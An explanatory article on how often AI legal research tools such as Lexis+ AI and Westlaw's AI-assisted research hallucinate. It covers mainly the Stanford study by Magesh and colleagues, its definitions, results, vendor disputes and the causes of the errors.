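# How reliable are AI legal research tools? Hallucination as measured by legal experts

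## What are AI legal research tools, and what counts as a hallucination?

AI legal research tools are software that answers legal questions in prose and cites cases, statutes and other legal sources in support. Most combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a searchable database of legal documents. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated the American legal research market, both launched such tools in late 2023, and smaller companies sell competing products.

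Lawyers, judges and vendors call it a hallucination when an AI legal research tool makes a false statement that reads like sound law or cites a source that does not support its claim. In the most notorious example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Products built for lawyers tend to fail less visibly. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of them in the spring of 2024 and found hallucinations in roughly 17 to 33 percent of answers. Interpreting these percentages requires a definition of hallucination, which has to start from what lawyers need a source to do. Most of the research concerns the United States, where every state has its own courts and law alongside the federal ones.

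### What a lawyer needs from a source

According to Chapman Law Library's explanation for students, the goal of legal research is to find the primary law that governs an issue, ideally law that binds the court in question. Primary law consists of constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Lawyers call such a source an authority. Textbooks, practice guides and articles are secondary sources, which may persuade a judge but are never binding, according to Scalia Law's *Sources of Legal Authority*.

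Whether a court must follow a legal authority depends first on where the court is. Georgetown Law's *Which Court Is Binding?* (2017) defines binding authority as law that a court must follow and persuasive authority as law that it may follow. Magesh and colleagues, for example, asked the tools whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes it hard for an employee to commute. The Act is a federal statute and applies across the country, but federal appeals courts can interpret it differently, and the Sixth Circuit is the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A federal trial judge in Ohio must follow the Supreme Court and the Sixth Circuit. The judge may disregard a decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, even if it is clear, recent and exactly on point.

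Only part of a binding decision is binding. The holding of a case is the court's disposition and the determinations necessary to reach it. Everything else in the opinion is *obiter dictum*, a thing said in passing, which lower courts need not follow. For example, if the Sixth Circuit dismissed an employee's claim because she filed it too late, and added that the Act would not have covered her commute anyway, the remark about commuting would be dictum. A lawyer who cited it as the rule in the Sixth Circuit would misstate the law, even if the quotation were accurate. The boundary is rarely this clear in real opinions, and Daily Journal's *What Is Necessary and What Is Wise* uses *Andrew v. White*, a Supreme Court decision of January 2025, to illustrate how hard it can be to draw. Opinions also recount the parties' arguments and the lower court's decision in the same style as the ruling itself.

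The law also changes over time, as courts overrule their own precedents, higher courts reverse lower ones, and legislatures amend statutes. Lawyers track these changes with a citator, a service that lists every later decision citing a given case and shows how those decisions treated it. Frank Shepard began selling the first famous citator in 1873, as gummed slips that lawyers pasted into their printed case reports, and American lawyers still speak of "Shepardizing" a case. Shepard's now belongs to LexisNexis. Westlaw released its competitor, KeyCite, in 1997, according to UNC Law Library's *From Westlaw to Westlaw Advantage* (2025). A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one of its points. The researcher still has to read the case, because the flag applies to the case as a whole and the point they need may still stand.

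A lawyer who relies on a citation assumes that the source exists, that it supports the sentence it follows, that this support comes from its holding, that it governs in the relevant court, and that nobody has since overturned it. A lawyer can check that the source exists in seconds, but needs legal judgment to check the rest.

### From question to answer

A language model working without outside sources writes what is likely given the patterns it learned from a very large amount of text during training. Magesh and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam. A model will probably give the right year for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, because so many texts mention the case. It may have learned little or nothing about an obscure case, and can then give a wrong year that looks just as plausible.

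In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds documents relevant to the question and gives their text to the language model, which then writes the answer. Such a system would handle the commuting question roughly as follows.

The lawyer types the question in ordinary English. Lexis+ AI does not need or support the AND and OR connectors used in older legal databases. The software converts the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares that list with the embeddings of documents in the database, often alongside a keyword search, and ranks the results. For this question, the results might include Sixth Circuit opinions on workplace accommodation, rulings from trial courts in Ohio, decisions of other circuits about commuting, and some cases that merely use similar words.

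Next, the software filters out some of the retrieved documents and extracts passages from others. Vendors decide how many documents to keep, how much of each to use, and whether to weigh the court and the date as well as the wording, but they publish little about these decisions. The products that Magesh and colleagues tested listed the retrieved documents but did not show users exactly which passages had gone to the model.

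The software then puts the chosen passages and the original question in a single prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model can draw on both the passages and what it learned in training, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will follow the passages when the two conflict.

Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They inferred that the tool might write its statements first and add citations in a second pass, while suppressing any case with a red flag. Vendors also describe other checks, such as the minimum of five "crucial checkpoints" that LexisNexis has mentioned for each prompt without much detail on what they involve.

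Errors can enter at any of these stages, for reasons that have as much to do with the law as with the software. The tools still improve on closed-book answers, because the full text of an opinion is a far better guide to its contents than a model's imprecise recall of it.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* points out that general chatbots also use a form of RAG when they search the web before replying, with the open web in place of a curated legal database. In August 2025 Thomson Reuters introduced Deep Research, which draws up a research plan and carries it out in several steps using Westlaw's own search tools. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) contrasts this with earlier AI-assisted research, which ran a search and summarised the results.

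### The products and their changing names

Readers of the studies have to match the product names in them to what vendors now sell. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and renamed it Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026. Protégé is the AI assistant inside it, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. Thomson Reuters launched Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in November 2023 and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on Practical Law, a library of more than 90,000 guides and other resources by the company's attorney editors, so it has no direct access to the general body of cases and statutes.

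CoCounsel began at Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million. The name now covers a wider suite, CoCounsel Legal, which includes Westlaw Advantage, the current version of Westlaw. Thomson Reuters' *Introducing CoCounsel Legal* describes Deep Research as the replacement for AI-Assisted Research for law schools. In August 2026, the company released another generation of the suite, built on software from the AI developer Anthropic.

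Four smaller products also appear in the research. Vincent AI came from the legal publisher vLex and now belongs to Clio, a practice-management software company that finished buying vLex in November 2025. Alexi is a Canadian research platform. Fastcase, a legal database company that Clio also owns, sued Alexi that same month over its use of licensed case law, according to LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025). The two companies were still in court in July 2026. Midpage, founded in New York in 2022, searches more than 16 million US court opinions and is available on its own site and inside Claude and ChatGPT, according to Legaltech Hub. Counsel Stack sells research together with a citation verifier. Its *Chat GPT for Lawyers* describes the company's database as tens of millions of authoritative sources.

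A figure published for "Lexis+ AI" describes the product as it was in the month it was tested. LexisNexis released what it called a second generation soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing in April 2024, and they noted that their results did not cover it. Figures for a Westlaw feature that Thomson Reuters has since replaced with a different kind of system call for even more caution.

### Correct, and properly supported

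Magesh and colleagues grade each answer on two scales, correctness and groundedness, because a tool can get the law right and cite a case that has nothing to do with it. Earlier work on general chatbots defined hallucination only by whether the legal fact the model stated was right or wrong, which is too coarse for a tool whose selling point is its citations.

An answer is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the question. It is incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information. Graders record a refusal if the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant.

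Graders assess groundedness, the link between an answer and its sources, only for correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key factual propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents. It is ungrounded if those propositions have no citation, and misgrounded if they have one but the source is misinterpreted or does not apply.

The two scales combine into three labels. An accurate answer is both correct and grounded. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer without the citations it needs. A hallucinated answer is either incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it states something false or wrongly presents a source as supporting what it states.

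Magesh and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which led to the warnings that American police give suspects before questioning, has no bearing on marriage.

| Hypothetical answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
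|---|---|---|---|
| The right exists, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| The right exists, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| The right exists, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

The answer citing *Miranda* and the answer with no citation both state the law correctly, but only the first counts as a hallucination. The reasoning is that it also implies that *Miranda* establishes the right, which is false. The uncited answer makes no false claim. It gives the lawyer no authority to cite in court, but the lawyer can see that the citation is missing.

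Lawyers and engineers also mean different things by "grounded". In computer science, an answer is grounded if it is faithful to the documents the system retrieved, relevant or not. Suppose a tool retrieves a Ninth Circuit decision for the Sixth Circuit commuting question, summarises it perfectly and cites it as the governing rule. An engineer could call that answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded, because they assess the search and the writing together and ask whether the answer rests on the law that governs the question.

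The grading scheme needed one adjustment, for questions with a false premise. One test query asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on someone's solar panels. No sensible authority supports this claim. The ideal reply would correct the assumption and cite a contrary case, but the graders also marked a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

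The definition is generous to the tools in one respect and strict in another. An answer that addresses only part of a question still counts as correct if everything in it is true, although an omitted exception can hurt a client as badly as a false rule. But a single inaccurate detail makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, and a citation to an overruled case counts as misgrounded even if the case would have given a lawyer a useful place to start reading. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness may lie on a spectrum.

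A harder objection is that the definition puts a true statement with a poor citation in the same category as an invented rule, which is much worse for a client. Magesh and colleagues answer that errors involving real sources may be more dangerous because they are harder to spot. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find nothing, but to discover that a real case does not support a claim, the lawyer has to read it, work out its authority and compare it with the claim. This is a good reason to count misgrounded answers as hallucinations, though it does not show that all hallucinations are equally serious. The resulting rate is best read as the share of answers a lawyer could not safely rely on without checking, and it is a poor measure of how much harm the errors would do.

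### "Hallucination-free"

Vendors made strong claims about hallucination well before anyone outside the companies had tested their products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in a February 2024 interview that RAG had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, found no published evidence for any of them and no agreement on what "hallucination" meant.

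The Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for an invented case, statute or regulation, and to treat other mistakes as a separate matter of accuracy. Two months earlier, another executive at the company had defined hallucinations in a press release as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false", which would include a false statement about a real case. The LexisNexis promise was narrower than either definition because it covered only the linked citations, not the sentences around them. After the Stanford tests, LexisNexis described its promise as "not perfection" but maintained that all linked citations were hallucination-free.

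The narrow usage has some merit, because a link that opens a real document protects against the failure in *Mata* that frightened lawyers in 2023. Tools may not always pass even that test, as Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases supposedly decided in 2025. Their main objection is that the test is far too easy, since a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would pass it.

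Two of their examples from Lexis+ AI show that an answer can be wrong even when it cites a real case. They asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, an unpublished and hardly notable decision by a different judge, apparently because the plaintiff's name and the frequent word "judge" made the text resemble the query. They also asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The tool presented the standard as current law, although it comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive symbol from the citator Shepard's, but *Reynolds* described *Casey* as it stood before *Dobbs*. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a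 plain-language summary of the research, warns that users may trust an answer too much when its sources only look authoritative.

Vendors have since changed their wording. LexisNexis now promises results that are "verified and traceable" and responses grounded in its own content, and Thomson Reuters (2026) describes every output of CoCounsel Legal as "grounded in verified, traceable legal authority". These phrases are still ambiguous, because an answer can be traceable to a real document, and grounded in it in the engineer's sense, even when the document does not govern the question. The same Thomson Reuters announcement includes a feature called Deep Research Verify, which is meant to check whether cited authority supports a particular legal assertion. That is a claim about groundedness in something close to the lawyer's sense, and outsiders could test it.

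### Why two rates may not be comparable

The five hypothetical answers about same-sex marriage show how much the hallucination rate for the same answers can vary with how it is defined. None of the five cites an invented case, so counting only fabricated sources gives a rate of zero. Counting false statements of law gives one in five, or 20 percent. The two-part definition also counts the *Miranda* answer, which raises the rate to 40 percent. Excluding the refusal from the total, on the grounds that the tool gave no answer to judge, raises it to two in four, or 50 percent.

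A tool that refused every question would never hallucinate, but it would be worthless. Magesh and colleagues report hallucinations both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions that the tool answered directly, and they report incomplete answers separately. Without the rate of incomplete answers, readers cannot tell whether a tool with a low hallucination rate answers carefully or rarely answers at all.

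Hallucination rates can also depend on answer length. Magesh and colleagues use an answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one hallucination. A claim-level rate would divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of all claims. Suppose each claim a tool makes has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10 percent chance of including an error, and an answer with twenty has about a 33 percent chance. Two tools with the same claim-level rate could therefore have very different answer-level rates merely because one writes longer answers. The answer-level rate is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to trust a whole memo, while the claim-level rate is more useful for estimating how many corrections the memo will need.

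Published hallucination rates are easy to compare wrongly. LLRX lists a rate of 58 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 from an earlier Stanford study of general chatbots, and 43 percent from the study by Magesh and colleagues. The researchers had changed the questions, the version of the model and the definition of hallucination, so the lower rate may not reflect progress, and the two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap each change explains.

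Subtracting an accuracy score from 100 can overstate a tool's hallucination rate. LLRX infers from scores of 78 to 81 percent in another benchmark that roughly one in five responses contains errors, but that follows only if the remaining answers were all wrong. Under the definitions of Magesh and colleagues, some of them could be refusals or true statements that lack a citation, which don't count as hallucinations.

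## How often did the leading commercial tools hallucinate when experts tested them?

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, reported the shares of accurate, incomplete and hallucinated answers for every product they tested. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent. GPT-4, included for comparison, hallucinated on 43 percent. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the final paper in April 2025, but the tests date from March to May 2024. The two vendors of the legal tools disputed the figures.

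### The questions

To test the vendors' claim that RAG had solved hallucination, the team assembled 202 open-ended questions about US law, divided into four groups.

| Group | Questions | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Bar exam problems, established rules and doctrines, how one Supreme Court case treated another | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Disagreements between appeals courts, recent changes in the law, Supreme Court issues, local court rules | Whether private parties in the Eighth Circuit can bring lawsuits under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act |
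| False premise | 22 | Requests that rest on a mistake about the law | A request for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can recover attorney's fees |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or citation of a case | What year did a New York court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

The 20 bar exam problems came from BARBRI, an exam preparation company, with the multiple-choice options removed. In one, a man tries to burn down his own warehouse, but the fuse fails. Arson in that jurisdiction means burning someone else's building, but his lawyer had told him that burning his own counts too. The question is whether he has committed attempted arson.

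Another 20 general questions came word for word from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for testing language models. The team wrote or adapted the other 162. It based its questions about disagreements among appeals courts on Bloomberg Law articles. To write ten of the false-premise questions, it picked court opinions at random, found a judge's short summary of what each held, and asked for a case holding the opposite.

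On March 22, 2024, before testing began, the team registered the questions on OSF, a registry for research plans. Registration guards against researchers changing questions after seeing the answers to get the error rate they want. The protection was incomplete because the team had already tried one question, about the "undue burden" standard in abortion cases, and it edited 15 others after registering them. Ten of those edits only made clear that a question concerned a federal court. Leaving out the edited questions lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

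The researchers pasted each question into the product's chat window by hand, starting a new conversation every time, and copied out the full answer. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access. The researchers queried GPT-4 through a programming interface, gave it no legal documents, and instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This instruction was meant to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but it may also have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Team members with legal expertise then graded every answer by hand.

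### The results

The counts below come from the paper's appendix. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 165 (21%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 66 of 151 (44%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 74 (46%) |
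| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 87 of 185 (47%) |

Some published figures differ slightly. The first version of the paper put the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI at 18 percent, for instance, and Stanford HAI gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34 percent. None of these differences affects the ranking.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same headline hallucination rate because each hallucinated on 34 of 202 questions. But Lexis+ AI gave 165 complete answers, while Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74. All of the hallucinations were in complete answers, so about one in five complete answers from Lexis+ AI was hallucinated, compared with nearly one in two from Ask Practical Law AI.

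Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another, so its hallucination rate on them was zero. Magesh and colleagues attribute the tool's low response rate to its lack of direct access to cases and statutes.

The hallucination rate across all questions suggests how many bad answers a firm would receive if its lawyers asked questions like these. The rate among complete answers is a better guide to how much to trust an answer a lawyer has already received. By that second measure, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and Lexis+ AI was significantly better than both.

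Magesh and colleagues attribute some of Westlaw's high rate to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A rough calculation suggests that length doesn't fully explain the rate. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31 percent of its complete answers would have contained at least one, but 44 percent did. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, yet the share of its complete answers with an error was slightly higher than Westlaw's.

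Many of the hallucinations misstated the law. Westlaw's tool described a federal policy on "fleeting expletives" in broadcasts as arbitrary and capricious, but the Supreme Court had found in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that it was not. Lexis+ AI stated that private lawsuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act can be brought only in state courts, a view the Supreme Court rejected in 2012. Ask Practical Law AI suggested that a dying person's statement could in theory be admissible in any federal case, but the rule it cited covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

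The tools also gave some very good answers. One question was whether a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by dismissed whistleblowers. It was inspired by a Supreme Court case, but Congress had since amended the statute. Lexis+ AI explained the question's mistaken premise and cited the updated section.

### Which questions caused trouble

The next table shows the results by group. Each cell gives the percentage of hallucinated answers, then the percentage of incomplete ones.

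| Group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 20 / 14 | 34 / 21 | 14 / 53 | 43 / 13 |
| Specific to a place or time | 19 / 14 | 41 / 14 | 26 / 60 | 49 / 4 |
| False premise | 18 / 9 | 23 / 5 | 5 / 91 | 9 / 0 |
| Factual recall | 3 / 47 | 17 / 77 | 13 / 80 | 57 / 13 |

Magesh and colleagues expected questions tied to a place or time to be difficult. Every product except Lexis+ AI hallucinated somewhat more often on these than on general questions, and Lexis+ AI did about equally well on both. Even among the general questions, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 6 of the 20 bar exam problems, and Westlaw's tool on 7.

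GPT-4 accurately handled 20 of the 22 questions with false premises, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool each handled 16. These questions were graded more leniently, which raised the scores a little. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate only once, because it declined to answer nearly every question.

On factual recall questions, the tools with a database hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had none. GPT-4 named the wrong author for nine opinions out of ten. Westlaw's tool named no wrong authors, but nine of its ten answers were incomplete. For a lawyer who can look up the author in seconds, an incomplete answer is a much smaller problem than a wrong name.

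The individual tasks are too small to support firm conclusions, but results differed widely on the 20 LegalBench questions about well-established rules. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine, GPT-4 hallucinated on one, and Lexis+ AI answered all 20 accurately. A textbook would answer these questions, yet access to a legal database evidently did not guarantee reliable answers to them.

### Two versions of the paper

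The first version of the Stanford study appeared in May 2024 and covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Critics immediately objected that it compared LexisNexis's main research tool with a narrower Thomson Reuters product. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) noted that the study also challenged a Thomson Reuters executive's statement that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", without acknowledging that the statement was about Westlaw's tool, which the team had not tested.

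In one of the paper's examples, Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but the tool's answer gave an invented reason for a dissent. Greg Lambert, who is responsible for knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's tool the same question, and it correctly answered that she had not dissented.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. He said the refusals illustrated the lack of transparency criticized in the paper. Thomson Reuters responded that researchers should use a product for its intended purpose, and that Practical Law was not intended for research into primary law. It then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool.

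Lambert was unimpressed by both sides. In *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, he wrote that Thomson Reuters had not released the tool to any academic institution, so the refusals did not single out Stanford. He also complained that the first version mentioned the substitution only on page 9, and he suspected the team had published early to pressure the company. His criticism of the comparison was fair, because a reader of the first version could easily have thought its results applied to Westlaw.

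The researchers put the questions to Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27 and released a new version of the paper on May 30. Westlaw's tool answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, the Thomson Reuters product they had tested earlier. That supports the company's point that Westlaw's tool was the right one for these questions, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

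LexisNexis also objected to the first version of the study. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. He told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination, though he said the company valued the framework.

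A little over a week later, LexisNexis cited the same study in its marketing. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated June 1, advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. By then, the version of the study that included Westlaw was out. In that version, Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at about one and a half times the rate of Westlaw's product, which was a closer comparison.

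### Ninety percent or forty-two

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded to the second version for Thomson Reuters. He supported independent benchmarks but said the tool was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests, "based on how our customers use it". The company had tested it on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was so much lower partly because the study included types of questions that the company rarely or never saw from customers.

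The two accuracy figures may not measure the same thing. The Stanford study classed a quarter of Westlaw's answers as incomplete rather than accurate, and Dahn did not explain how his graders scored refusals or missing citations. If they left out refusals or passed correct answers that lacked citations, that would explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the study classed 33 percent of Westlaw's answers as hallucinated, while at most about 10 percent can have been inaccurate in the company's tests.

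Dahn did not name the unusual question types, so nobody outside the company can remove them and recalculate. But removing the two groups that look least like ordinary legal research, the false-premise and factual-recall questions, raises every product's hallucination rate. On the remaining 150 questions, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated 19 percent of the time, Westlaw's tool 37 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. Also removing the questions about how one case treated another, and those to which the team had added irrelevant text, leaves 120. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 40 percent of these.

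This is good evidence that trick questions did not inflate the results, but weaker evidence about everyday use, because the remaining questions were still deliberately hard. Lambert did not accuse the team of cherry-picking, but said the questions were designed to challenge the tools and asked readers to keep that in mind.

Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions may not represent what lawyers typically ask, and they say their hallucination rate is not an estimate for all legal queries. They defend using difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, changing or different from one court to the next, and because vendors had advertised the tools without excluding such questions. Only the vendors know what users ask, and that could change, because lawyers decide what to ask partly according to how reliable they think a tool is.

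The study therefore shows that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an average lawyer would have encountered one. Thomson Reuters was in a position to provide that figure. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes another legal blog's complaint that the vendors disputed the study's method and cited internal data they had not made public.

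### Sample size and strict grading

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that 202 questions is a small sample by the standards of AI testing, and attribute this to restricted access to the products and the manual work that each answer required. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals for the hallucination rate are about 12 to 23 percent for Lexis+ AI and about 27 to 39 percent for Westlaw's tool. The sample is large enough to show that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often on questions of this kind, but too small to estimate either rate precisely.

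Results for the smaller groups of questions are much less certain. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 4 of the 22 false-premise questions, which is compatible with an underlying rate of about 7 to 39 percent. The researchers also recorded only one answer to each question, and they note that asking again can produce a different answer.

Lambert also objected to the grading, because one wrong point out of five made a whole answer incorrect. On the ten questions that asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, the graders marked an answer incorrect even for omitting the court or giving a year that was off by one. Those ten questions contributed only 4 of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations and 1 of Lexis+ AI's 34.

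Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, developed the objection further. He argued that a single error rate hides large differences in harm, and divided errors into three kinds:

- A wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, in his view, because the researcher will notice on reading the source.
- A wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer often contradicts the rest of the answer, which alerts the reader.
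- An entirely wrong answer is more dangerous, because checking the cited sources does not always expose it. Dahn called these answers "quite rare" in the company's tests but gave no number.

Magesh and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that wrong references are potentially more dangerous than invented cases. They and Dahn disagree mostly about how lawyers behave. Dahn assumes a lawyer who reads every source before relying on an answer, and many of these errors would indeed be harmless to that lawyer. Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every proposition and citation uses up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

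In the same essay, Dahn said he preferred the word "errors" to "hallucinations" because customers care at least as much about real cases that don't fit the question as about invented ones. The researchers used a broad definition for a similar reason. Dahn also conceded that even with an error rate of 1 percent, lawyers would still have to check every answer.

The team has published a random half of its questions, with the tools' answers and the grades, so anyone with the legal knowledge could regrade the answers under a milder scheme.

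### What has happened since 2024

Pfeifer said that the second generation of Lexis+ AI, released in late April 2024, addressed many of the problems the paper reported. Magesh and colleagues had noticed the tool's answers changing during the study, but they caution that a vendor can correct particular errors without solving the general problem, because the only way to test these products is to send the vendor the questions. They have therefore kept the other half of their questions private.

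The products have changed far more since then. According to LLRX, the study predates both Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and CoCounsel Legal, which came out in August 2025. The 2024 results therefore don't establish the error rates of the current products. Those rates may be much lower, but showing that would take a new test.

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of the questions on the current LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, though this would be fairly straightforward because the questions are public.

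In February 2025, three law librarians presented a small comparison that is the closest thing to a second test of the same product lines. According to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025), they tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research scenarios. That is far too few to yield an error rate, but all three products handled basic questions, and each had its own strengths and occasional inconsistencies.

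Papers still cite the 2024 figures, sometimes in altered form. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites the study for errors in about one in six queries, which matches the rates for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but is half of Westlaw's. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that the study found fabricated citations in 17 to 33 percent of responses, but Magesh and colleagues gave no separate rate for fabricated citations. Many of the hallucinations they describe involve real cases that the tools misread or misapplied.

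Larger evaluations have left the same gap. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, included CoCounsel in a study of seven legal tasks, but none was case-law research. Its later study did cover legal research and published results for Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor also took part but then declined to make its results public.

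## Why does searching a legal database not prevent the errors?

A language model with a legal database doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, but the search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misread what it receives. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and identified four causes. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to.

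| Contributing cause | What goes wrong | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | The search misses the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | The answer relies on law from the wrong court, statute or period | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | The model misreads a source or draws the wrong conclusion from it | 28% | 61% | 49% |
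| Agreeing with a mistaken user | The answer accepts a false assumption in the question | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because several causes can contribute to one answer.

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had trouble finding the right law about equally often, even though these percentages make Lexis+ AI look worse at searching. The percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often. Poor retrieval contributed to roughly 16 hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 13 from Westlaw's tool, and inapplicable authority contributed to roughly 13 and 15. Reasoning errors contributed to about 10 and 40, which accounts for nearly all of the gap in hallucinations. The retrieval percentages are higher for Lexis+ AI mainly because it made few reasoning errors.

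It is less clear why Westlaw's tool made so many errors. Magesh and colleagues report that its search results often seemed relevant and helpful, but the model did not always reason through them correctly. Its longer answers seem to explain only part of the difference.

Some of these errors may have occurred earlier, when the software selected passages for the model. The researchers could not see those passages. If the software included an opinion's account of the facts but left out the ruling, the resulting mistake would look like a reasoning error. Magesh and colleagues therefore present the causes as likely explanations and say they could not trace each hallucination to a single point of failure.

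### Similar words, different law

Most retrieval software looks for text that resembles the question, and legal terms can look alike without being related. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a separate legal term.

The question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten led to a longer chain of errors. No document could answer it, but the search still ranked *Luther v. Locke* first. A similarity search ranks whatever the database contains, so it always returns a top result unless the vendor sets a minimum score.

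The model then had to answer a question about Wilgarten using an opinion that had nothing to do with him. It attributed the opinion to Wilgarten and wrote in its summary that the plaintiff had appealed a decision by a Judge Ellis. Judge Brinkema had written the opinion, which dealt with an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. A conventional search restricted to opinions by Wilgarten would presumably have correctly returned no results.

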